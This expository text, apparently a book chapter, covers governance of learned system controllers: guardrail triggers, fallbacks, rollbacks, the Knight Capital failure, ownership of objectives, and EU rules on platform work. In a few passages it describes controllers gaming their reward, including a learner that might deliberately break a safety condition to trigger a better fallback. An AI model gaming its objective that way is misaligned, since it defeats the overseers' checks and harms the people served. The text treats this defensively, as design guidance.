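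Saxena and colleagues object that SOL ties each safeguard to one agent, so several agents could each pass their own checks but together treat a customer unfairly. They also say that SOL leaves developers with a lot of work. Wang and colleagues accept that defining the safeguards takes effort, but argue that managing an unprotected agent later takes more. Their core-lending agent needed 1,990 lines of code, compared with 1,900 for an earlier version without the full set of safeguards. Most of the effort probably goes into deciding what to measure, which a line count doesn't capture.

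### What has followed

Wang, Das and colleagues at Microsoft later trained a model on past records rather than on live servers, partly because this is safer (*ProtoRAIL*, 2025). The model decides how much more processor capacity the company can promise customers than its servers have. In a replay of two weeks of records, it saved 20.5% of core-hours, compared with 5.2% for the existing rule. In May 2025 the team was running pilots on Microsoft's own workloads and still planning full deployment.

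The guardrail scheme is part of the project to build a learning-directed operating system. The project's SIGOPS article still lists monitors that run inside the system among the project's needs, and says that no unified mechanism exists for replacing arbitrary operating-system policies. Linux has included a general monitor since version 6.0, but *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) reports that this monitor can only log a violation or halt the system. The paper proposes a way to enforce rules on particular programs instead.

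For processor scheduling, however, Linux has an automatic fallback. The Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* describes how to load a new scheduler into a running machine, whether people wrote it or a search found it. If the kernel detects an internal error or a task that is ready to run but gets no turn, it removes the new scheduler and returns every task to the default one. An operator can force the same switch with a key combination.

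Detection takes time even here. In a sample log that Heo, one of the developers, published with the code, the kernel disables a scheduler because its watchdog, a timer that must check in regularly, has not done so for 5.001 seconds. *BPF extensible scheduler class* (Heo and Vernet, 2022) sets the longest permitted timeout at 30 seconds. This mechanism could catch a scheduler that never runs a waiting task, but not one that runs every task in time while wasting a third of the machine's capacity, so an operator would still need guardrails on the quality of the results.

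### How to set a trigger

A sensitive guardrail acts quickly but raises more false alarms. Suppose a scheduler finishes 100 jobs a minute, and the share that miss their deadlines is normally 3% but rises to 10% after a fault. A guardrail checks once a minute, and a check fails if more than 5% of that minute's jobs were late. Even when nothing is wrong, about 8% of checks fail by chance. The operator can reduce false alarms by requiring several failed checks in a row before taking control back from the scheduler.

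| Failed checks required in a row | False alarms | Average time to detect the fault | Extra late jobs by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 a day | 1.1 minutes | 7 |
| 2 | 9 a day | 2.2 minutes | 15 |
| 3 | 5 a week | 3.4 minutes | 24 |
| 4 | 1 every 18 days | 4.6 minutes | 33 |

Requiring four failed checks instead of one almost eliminates false alarms, but it means roughly 25 more late jobs for each real fault. That is worthwhile if the jobs are reports, but not if each late job endangers somebody. A real system would have more false alarms than the table shows, because busy minutes tend to come together and the table's figures were calculated as if each minute's result were independent of the next.

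For severe faults, a separate guardrail could act immediately instead of waiting for four checks. It could trigger when more than 20 out of 100 jobs are late, which would practically never happen by chance if 3% are normally late. With only 20 jobs a minute, two late ones would exceed the 5% threshold and about 12% of checks would fail even in normal operation, so the guardrail should count late jobs over a longer period.

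Before setting the threshold, engineers should measure how often the trusted scheduler would cross it. Saxena and colleagues point out that hand-written policies also violate reasonable targets. If the trusted scheduler has a late rate of 6% every Monday morning, switching to it then because the learned scheduler has reached 5% will not help. They suggest starting with loose thresholds and tightening them automatically as the system runs. This could work well if the controller is performing well, but if it is already performing badly, its record is a poor guide to what is normal.

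A guardrail's metric matters more than its exact threshold. Saxena and colleagues suggest that engineers can often take the performance metric from the controller's reward. Such a guardrail would catch a controller whose reward falls because conditions have changed, but it would miss specification gaming, because the reward stays high. A scheduler rewarded for a low mean completion time therefore also needs a guardrail on something outside its reward, such as the age of the oldest waiting job.

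SOL's agents follow this principle. The core-lending model learns from processor use, while the check on its results measures how long customers' virtual machines wait for a core. The overclocking agent's reward depends on instructions per second, and its check uses the share of processor cycles that do useful work. But both of the overclocking agent's measurements come from the processor's own counters, so one faulty driver could distort both. A fully independent check would need a different instrument as well as a different formula.

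### Switching off, switching on and oscillation

If the same threshold switches a learned controller off and back on, the system may keep alternating between it and the fallback. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) avoids this in a simulated load balancer, a program that distributes requests among servers. A simple fallback policy takes over when any server's queue reaches 100 requests, and the learned policy returns only when every queue is empty. If it returned when the longest queue fell to 99, a single badly placed request could trigger the fallback again.

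Waiting for an empty queue before restoring the controller works only if the queue sometimes empties. In a factory that always has work waiting, an operator might switch off the controller when the queue reaches 100 jobs and allow it back once the queue has stayed below 40 for an hour. A sustained drop is better evidence of recovery than a single low reading.

Separate guardrails can also work against each other, as Saxena and colleagues warn. Suppose one turns off ten machines when power use exceeds 500 kilowatts, and another turns on ten when the average wait exceeds five minutes. If 50 machines use 520 kilowatts and running only 40 raises the average wait to eight minutes, each guardrail will keep triggering the other, and ten machines will switch off and on indefinitely. A minimum time between changes would slow the switching but not resolve the conflict. Somebody has to decide which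 limit matters more. Engineers can find such conflicts beforehand by triggering the guardrails together in a simulator.

### What a fallback inherits

Robotics engineers use the term runtime assurance for switching from a learned controller to a verified fallback, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026). But even a verified fallback starts with the queues and half-finished work that the failing controller left.

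A fallback that can only just handle a normal day may be inadequate when a controller fails, because it must also clear the backlog. Suppose 100 jobs arrive each minute, but the failing controller completes only 80. If the guardrail takes half an hour to act, 600 jobs will be waiting. A fallback that completes 105 jobs a minute reduces the backlog by only five a minute, so it needs two hours to clear it. Each extra minute before the guardrail acts adds four minutes to the recovery.

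Tasks still have to run while Linux removes a faulty scheduler, so the kernel gives each one a short turn, five milliseconds by default, until the normal scheduler takes over.

*Physical AI* warns that a shared sensor, model or timing failure can defeat both the check on a controller's action and the fallback. If a server-room thermometer reads too low, for example, the old cooling rules will respond to the same false temperature as the controller. The survey also distinguishes reaching a safe state from being able to resume the task. Before giving control back, an operator needs to confirm both that the symptoms have stopped and that their cause is gone.

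Returning control to the controller automatically makes sense when the cause was temporary, such as a burst of demand. SOL withholds the model's predictions but lets it keep learning and predicting, so the accuracy check can show when the model has recovered. If the controller made an illegal decision, exploited its objective or had control withdrawn several times in a day, it should stay off until somebody has found out why.

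### Learning while somebody else is driving

Fallback complicates training for a controller that learns as it runs. In the load balancer, the learned policy chooses a server for each request and decides how long to wait before sending a backup copy to another. Backup copies help when one server is slow, but they add work, and too many can overwhelm every server. The fallback sends each request to the shortest queue and makes no copies. Mao and colleagues call the fallback "training wheels" because it keeps the system from failing while the policy learns.

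If the learner received only its ordinary reward, it could learn to cause trouble on purpose. Early in training, the fallback performs better than the learner's nearly random choices, so breaking the safety condition quickly would improve the score. Mao and colleagues therefore add a penalty for time under the fallback. Training minimises

cost = Σ (t_i − t_{i−1}) × (M_i + β × F_i)

where t_i is the time of decision *i*, M_i is the number of unfinished requests (including copies), and F_i is 1 while the fallback is in charge and 0 otherwise. They set β to 500, so each second under the fallback costs as much as having 500 extra unfinished requests.

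The method was tested on ten simulated servers with sudden changes in workload, one of which doubled the rate of requests. After each change, the learned policy soon filled a queue and the fallback took over. The policy then tried more random choices for a while and adapted. No queue reached 300 requests, and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds. On two of the workloads, the adapted policy had response times 9.8% and 11.5% lower than the best fixed rule. Without the fallback, queues grew without limit within the first 1% of the experiment.

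Mao and colleagues also prove that blocking the unsafe states does not change which policy is best, as long as the best policy would never enter them. That condition may fail in practice. If a burst of requests would push some queue past 100 under any policy, the learner is penalised for something it could not prevent and may become too cautious. Their claim that the learner never does worse than the fallback also needs qualifying, because the fallback takes over only after a queue has reached 100. Had it been running from the start, it might have kept the queue shorter.

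The method also loses training data. The training algorithm learns only from the results of the policy's own decisions, so everything that happens under the fallback is left out. If the fallback runs for 40% of a difficult week, the policy learns nothing from that 40%, which may be the part it most needs to learn from. Mao and colleagues suggest adapting methods that can learn from another controller's decisions, but leave this to later research.

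### What a rollback has to restore

A fallback switches to a different controller, while a rollback returns the system to an earlier known version. If last night's retraining produced a bad policy, a fallback to hand-written rules can stop the harm within seconds. Engineers can then restore last week's policy, although a complete rollback has to cover more than the policy.

| What to restore | What can go wrong otherwise |
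|---|---|
| Policy | The faulty decision rule stays in use |
| Objective version | The next training run recreates the same behaviour |
| Settings | An old policy receives inputs or limits meant for the new one |
| Learned state | Estimates that the bad policy updated continue to affect decisions |
| Queued work | Jobs wait in places the old policy would not have chosen |
| Training data | Records from the incident influence later policies |

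Queued work is the hardest of these to put back. An operator can restore last week's code, but the queue will have changed since then because new jobs have arrived and some of the old ones have finished. Moving all the misplaced jobs at once could cause more disruption than leaving them where they are. The realistic aim is to find the jobs most at risk, such as those close to their deadlines, and let the restored controller handle the rest.

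How engineers should treat data recorded during a failure depends on what failed. If a sensor gave false readings, they should keep those records out of training. If the readings were correct but the decisions were bad, the records are useful evidence of what bad decisions do. A model that predicts a cooling plant's energy use could learn from them, but a controller that imitates past decisions should not. Engineers can make this choice later only if every record shows which policy, objective and settings were in use at the time. The choice matters most for systems that retrain on all their past data, like the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, because one bad week can affect every later version.

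The restored parts also have to work together. An old policy may never have run with the current settings, so restoring only the policy could create an untested combination.

### The rollback that made things worse

On 1 August 2012, a hand-written order router failed at Knight Capital, an American broker. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. It is the order that settled the case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against Knight, which did not admit or deny the findings.

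Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and signalled Power Peg to stop, and did not retest what remained. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July a technician copied the code to the router's eight servers in stages but missed one, and nobody checked the work.

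On the morning of the launch, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working count. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit.

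While the orders continued, Knight's technology team tried to find the fault on the live system. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg in the old code, so those seven servers began running it as well.

The router had no learned components, so the case provides no evidence about how often learned controllers fail. Its most direct cause was an ordinary release error, in which somebody forgot to update a server. The failure to stop the losses is more relevant, because any automatic controller can repeat a mistake faster than people can diagnose it.

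The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check doesn't require understanding how the router works, so it would suit a neural network equally well. It could have shown within moments that the router was trading far more shares than customers had ordered. Comparing data sent with data received would likewise expose a transfer program that saved money by leaving out some of the data, as one did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

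A guardrail must do more than record a violation, as the e-mails show. A learned controller may produce a warning whenever its inputs look unfamiliar, and staff who receive hundreds of harmless ones will stop reading them. Each warning needs either an automatic response or a named person who must answer it within a set time.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems. An organisation that finds its scheduler exploiting one gap in an objective can make the same mistake by closing only that gap.

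The SEC's order against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle the case, found that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, they kept looking for the cause while the losses grew. A fault in a learned controller may take days to trace, so staff need a rule that lets them switch the controller off before they understand what went wrong.

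## Who owns the objective and answers for the result?

Staff can switch off a faulty controller quickly only if they have the authority to do it. Other decisions about a learned controller also need a named owner, because training produces behaviour that no individual chose. If a schedule harms somebody, the engineers can blame the objective they were given, the managers can blame the training, and the operators can say they only ran the system.

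### Six decisions and their owners

A company might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Question | Owner | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as a good schedule? | Head of the service that depends on it | A representative of the people who wait |
| Limits | What may the controller never do? | Safety or compliance manager | The objective's owner |
| Release | May this version take over? | A senior engineer outside the team that built it | The owner of the limits |
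| Emergency stop | Should the fallback take over now? | The operator on duty | Nobody |
| Retraining | Which updates can go live without a person's approval? | Head of the team that trains the controller | The release owner |
| Retirement | When do the controller, its code and its data go? | Head of operations | The owner of whatever replaces it |

The operator should be able to stop the controller without anyone else's approval, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a delayed one. To turn it back on, the operator should need the release owner's agreement. It is easy to forget to remove a controller that is no longer used. The old function that caused Knight Capital's trading failure was still on the servers nine years after it went out of use.

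The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models divides responsibility in a similar way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that providers must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The code does not apply to schedulers, but its division is a useful model. For a scheduler, the board would oversee the arrangements, the people who run the controller would own its risks, specialists would help them and monitor the results, and auditors would check that the arrangements work.

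The code also requires providers to give these people staff, money, information and computing power. A release owner who can't rerun a simulation has to rely on the developers' own report.

### Why the team paid on a metric should not approve changes to it

In the review example, pairing jobs that read the same data cuts the company's mean completion time from 30 minutes to 28.5 and does little harm. Also postponing the research team's long jobs would cut it to 27.9, and using the standby machines instead of postponing them would cut it to 27.6.

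Suppose the scheduling team earns a bonus if the mean falls below 28 minutes. If it makes only the harmless change, it misses the target by half a minute. It gets the bonus if it decides that long jobs deserve no extra weight, or that the company can manage with fewer standby machines. Both are matters of judgement, so an honest team could convince itself of either. It could also redefine the metric, for example by leaving out cancelled jobs, although some users cancel because they have waited too long.

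These engineers probably understand the scheduler best, so they should propose changes and supply the evidence. Somebody whose pay does not depend on the metric should approve the changes. The approver also needs a reason to say yes, because someone who is blamed for every failure and gets no credit for savings will tend to refuse everything. Here, refusing the pairing change would mean 1,500 more minutes of user waiting a day, and the approver should have to justify that.

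### A one-page objective record

The owner needs a written statement of what the objective is for and where it falls short. This invented record is for the same company's scheduler:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 4, in force from 7 December 2026. Version 3 gave every job equal weight. |
| Owner | Head of data services |
| Purpose | Finish each day's jobs promptly without making one team bear most of the delay |
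| Proxy | Each unfinished job costs 1 point a minute, or 3 points if it needs more than an hour of machine time |
| Known gaps | Splitting a long job into ten short ones raises its weight from 3 to 10. An urgent report counts the same as one that nobody reads. |
| Limits | Standby machines are for failures only. Payroll finishes by 06:00 on payday. No job waits more than four hours to start. If these conflict, payroll comes first. |
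| Affected groups | The research team, which submits most of the long jobs; employees waiting to be paid; engineers on call |
| Fallback | The old hand-written scheduler. It takes over if any job has waited three hours, or when the operator decides. It also runs on two days a month to stay in working order. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if long jobs exceed 3% of the total (now about 1%) |

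The entry for known gaps helps a later reviewer interpret strange behaviour. If users start splitting their jobs, the reviewer can see that the company knew about this weakness and accepted it. The entry for affected groups makes the owner consider who will lose before the schedule takes effect. In Boston, families learned this only from the published timetable.

The fallback takes over after three hours because it needs time to start the job before the four-hour limit. The early review exists because the company chose the weight of 3 when long jobs were rare, and the same weight could delay short jobs much more if long jobs became common.

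The approved record also has to match the software. The release system can enforce this by storing the objective's version number with each trained policy and rejecting any policy whose number differs from the record's.

### Which changes reopen approval?

| Change | Main risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weight or definition | Different people gain and lose | The objective's owner approves it after a full review |
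| New input data | The controller treats some jobs or people differently because of it | The owners of the objective and the limits approve it after comparing decisions with and without the data |
| New hardware | The simulator, forecasts or limits no longer fit the equipment | The release owner approves it after new tests, but the objective stands |
| Scheduled retraining with nothing else changed | Bad data produces a bad policy | Automatic tests decide, and a person steps in if one fails |

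The size of a change to a weight is a poor guide to whether it needs approval. In the paint shop, raising the weight on lateness from 0.1 to 0.5 does not affect the choice between cleaning a cabin and letting a red part run late, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 reverses that choice. Every change to a weight should therefore go to the owner, who can approve it quickly if a replay shows that few decisions differ.

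Whether people can approve every retraining depends on how often it happens. A person could review each new version of Alibaba's stock-ordering system, since there are only about nine a year. For a controller that retrains daily, like the one in the Trane trials, two-hour reviews would take 730 hours a year, nearly half of one person's working time. DiDi's system updates every ten seconds, which is too often for a person to approve each update.

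The alternative is to approve a set of bounds once and let the controller update itself within them. A new version might go live automatically if it uses the same objective and runtime filter, scores within 2% of the last approved version on held-out data, and does not make any group's average wait more than 10% longer. Each new version has to be compared with the last one that a person approved. If it were compared only with the previous day's version, long jobs could wait 1% longer every day, and after 90 days they would wait almost two and a half times as long without any version failing a check.

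Requiring a person to approve every update is better for catching harms that nobody thought to measure, because the reviewer may notice something odd. But it keeps an outdated policy in use for longer, and reviewers who see a nearly identical version every morning are likely to stop looking closely. A sensible compromise is to approve routine updates automatically and have a person review one version a month in depth.

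The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned in advance and documented for the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### Voluntary frameworks and binding rules

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Among other things, it recommends that organisations document roles and assign responsibility for disengaging a system that does not perform as intended. It does not specify limits for a company's scheduler.

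ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, is also voluntary, but a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. The standard covers the management system around AI, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for setting objectives, but the company can follow it and still choose a bad objective.

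Financial regulators have gone further. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have someone designated by senior management authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. Firms must test algorithms away from the live market and set limits before deploying them. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also have a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and must validate their systems every year.

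The US market-access rule, under which the SEC brought its case against Knight, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

A scheduler's operator could adopt most of this, including the named authoriser, the second team of monitors and the five-second alerts. The kill function would need to hand control quickly to the fallback rather than just stop the scheduler, because stopping it leaves every job waiting.

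### Factory controllers that could injure someone

Choosing the next part to spray does not normally endanger anyone if separate equipment stops the machinery when somebody opens a guard. Engineers design this equipment to functional-safety standards such as ISO 13849-1, which grades the reliability of a machine's safety controls. The simplest way to govern a learned scheduler in a factory is to make it unable to override that equipment.

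EU law makes a similar distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the regulation's recitals, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only to improve performance or efficiency do not qualify.

The test therefore depends on the system's purpose, but a system meant to improve efficiency can also affect safety. A scheduler that shortens the gaps between parts could make workers hurry near moving equipment. The factory would need to assess that risk regardless of how the scheduler is classified under the AI Act.

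The Omnibus also moved the regulation of AI in machines mainly to the EU's machinery law, an arrangement that *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* calls a sectoral approach. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that harmonised standards for AI under that law are not yet available. Manufacturers must still meet the law's essential health and safety requirements, and until those standards are available they can rely on relevant standards adopted under the AI Act.

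### When the schedule governs people

The AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, meaning they are legal but subject to extra requirements, including human oversight. One of these uses is allocating work based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, gives examples of what does and does not count as high-risk.

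| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Ranks workers for shifts by punctuality, missed shifts, refused offers and ratings | Yes |
| Withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline jobs | Yes |
| Adjusts drivers' pay according to ratings and completion times | Yes |
| Assigns work by stated availability or a required forklift permit | No |
| Assigns deliveries to whoever is nearest | Generally no |
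| Tracks parcels and reports possible errors only to the employee in charge | No |

A small technical change can make a scheduler start allocating work according to workers' behaviour. Suppose a warehouse assigns shifts by availability and permits. Some workers often miss shifts, so its engineers add each worker's attendance record to improve the forecast. The scheduler now allocates work according to behaviour, even if the objective and the code for ranking shifts are unchanged. This is a strong reason to review a scheduler's approval when new input data is added.

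Under the draft, a company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a person who approves the schedule, because that doesn't change the system's purpose. It also can't split the scheduler into a forecasting program and a ranking program and have each assessed separately if together they influence decisions about workers. Using apparently neutral criteria doesn't avoid the category either if they stand in for nationality or ethnicity. A learned controller could start using such a substitute, such as workers' home addresses, without anybody intending it.

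These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new date holds whether or not the standards are finished. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining a scheduler on newer data may not count as such a change, while giving it a new objective probably would, but no court has yet ruled on this.

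### The Platform Work Directive

Many of the schedulers at companies such as Uber and Deliveroo decide who gets the next job. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers these platforms whichever inputs the scheduler uses. An app that offers each delivery to the nearest courier would generally fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but the directive would still apply. Its rules on automated decisions protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

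Platforms must tell workers the main parameters their systems use and the relative importance of each. They must do this before introducing any change that affects working conditions. A platform would therefore have to tell its couriers before giving speed more weight in its objective, if the change affected their work.

A platform can easily tell how much each input influences the decisions of a hand-written formula. If the scheduler is a neural network, the platform knows the weights in the reward but has to estimate each input's influence. Explanation methods can disagree, so the platform should also test its explanation by changing one input at a time.

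Other provisions deal with what happens after a decision:

- Platforms must employ enough competent people to oversee the system, with the authority to override it and protection from dismissal for doing so.
- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and for a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.
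- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers, with their representatives involved.
- Platforms must consult those representatives about substantial changes. In countries where a platform has more than 250 workers, it must pay the reasonable costs of an expert to advise them.

Breaking the rules on automated management can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is the same limit as in the EU's data-protection law.

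A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. The day after the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that only four of the 27 member states had complied. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted only three, without Lithuania, in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026), and found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft.

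The count leaves out partial compliance. According to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. The European Commission can take the remaining governments to court, and the EU's Court of Justice has imposed fines for similar delays, including €34 million on Germany in 2025 for a late whistle-blower protection law. Most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers can't yet rely on the full set of rules in national law.

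### Which learned schedulers fall outside these laws

Most controllers in production today fall outside both sets of rules on managing workers because they place virtual machines, order goods or adjust cooling equipment. DiDi's matching of drivers to riders would fall under the directive if the company used it in the EU.

A shift scheduler used by an employer that is not a platform falls outside the directive, but it comes under the AI Act's high-risk rules if it uses workers' behaviour. A factory scheduler that only puts parts in order falls outside both, although it may set the pace of people's work. The draft guidelines exclude many day-to-day decisions, such as when someone takes a break within an assigned shift, as long as the total break time stays the same.

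Some schedulers could be high-risk for other reasons. The AI Act's list includes systems that dispatch emergency services, systems that assign students to schools, and safety components of critical digital infrastructure. A cooling controller that only saves energy in a data centre should fall outside the last category, but one also meant to prevent dangerous overheating might not.

For schedulers outside these laws, the company decides almost everything about governance, subject to its contracts and general law. The owner of a postponed computing job normally has no legal right to an explanation or a review. A company can still offer both, and complaints from people whose work is delayed are an easy way to discover a flaw in the objective.

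### Can people oversee automated decisions?

Many of these rules rely on a person to notice a bad decision and overrule it, but experiments give reasons to doubt that people will do this reliably. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flying task with fully reliable instruments, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid performed worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when the instruments contradicted it.

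Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. The paper did not study schedulers, where an overseer faces thousands of small decisions instead of a few large ones. That probably makes oversight harder, because one misplaced job rarely looks important.

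An organisation can measure whether its overseers are paying attention. Suppose a platform's software proposes 200 account suspensions a day, of which ten are mistakes. One reviewer working seven hours has about two minutes for each. If the reviewer approves them all without reading, 95% of the decisions will be correct, so a high rate of agreement with the software doesn't measure how well the reviewer is checking.

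The platform could mix in 20 proposals it knows are wrong, and cancel any suspension that results. If the reviewer approves 15 of them, they are probably also approving about seven or eight of the ten real mistakes each day. The remedy may be more reviewers, or better evidence beside each proposal. No team could review every ordinary job assignment, so overseers should study patterns in them, such as which couriers' waiting times have risen.

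There is little direct evidence on whether the new rules improve schedules. Europinione reports a survey by Eurofound, an EU research agency, in which over 40% of platform workers described intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like management of their tasks. The survey shows why legislators acted and gives later researchers a baseline, but it can't show whether the rules work because it came out before the deadline for national laws.

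### When documentation replaces control

A common objection to this kind of governance is that companies produce documents instead of controlling their systems. A record of a scheduler's objective can be complete and up to date while the scheduler does something else. Knight's losses came about a year after the market-access rule began to apply, so a detailed legal duty did not by itself give the company a working control.

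The objection is a good reason to connect each important entry in the record to an automatic action. In the invented record, the three-hour wait triggers the fallback, and the release system rejects a policy trained under the wrong version of the objective. The ban on using standby machines belongs in the runtime filter. Some entries can't be enforced automatically. The list of affected groups, for example, is useful only if the owner talks to the people in them.

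Auditors can also check whether the approval process has changed any decisions. If the approver has not refused a release, altered a limit or sent back an objective in two years, the proposals may all have been good, or the approval may be a formality. Submitting a deliberately flawed change, with safeguards to stop it from going live, would help show which is true.

A stricter option is to let approval expire, so that the fallback takes over if nobody renews the objective by its review date. This discourages people from ignoring the review, but it could also remove a good controller because the owner was away, so the owner needs a deputy and a month's warning. Managers may refuse an expiry date because they doubt the fallback could cope. In that case, they should repair the fallback first, since they would also depend on it in an emergency.
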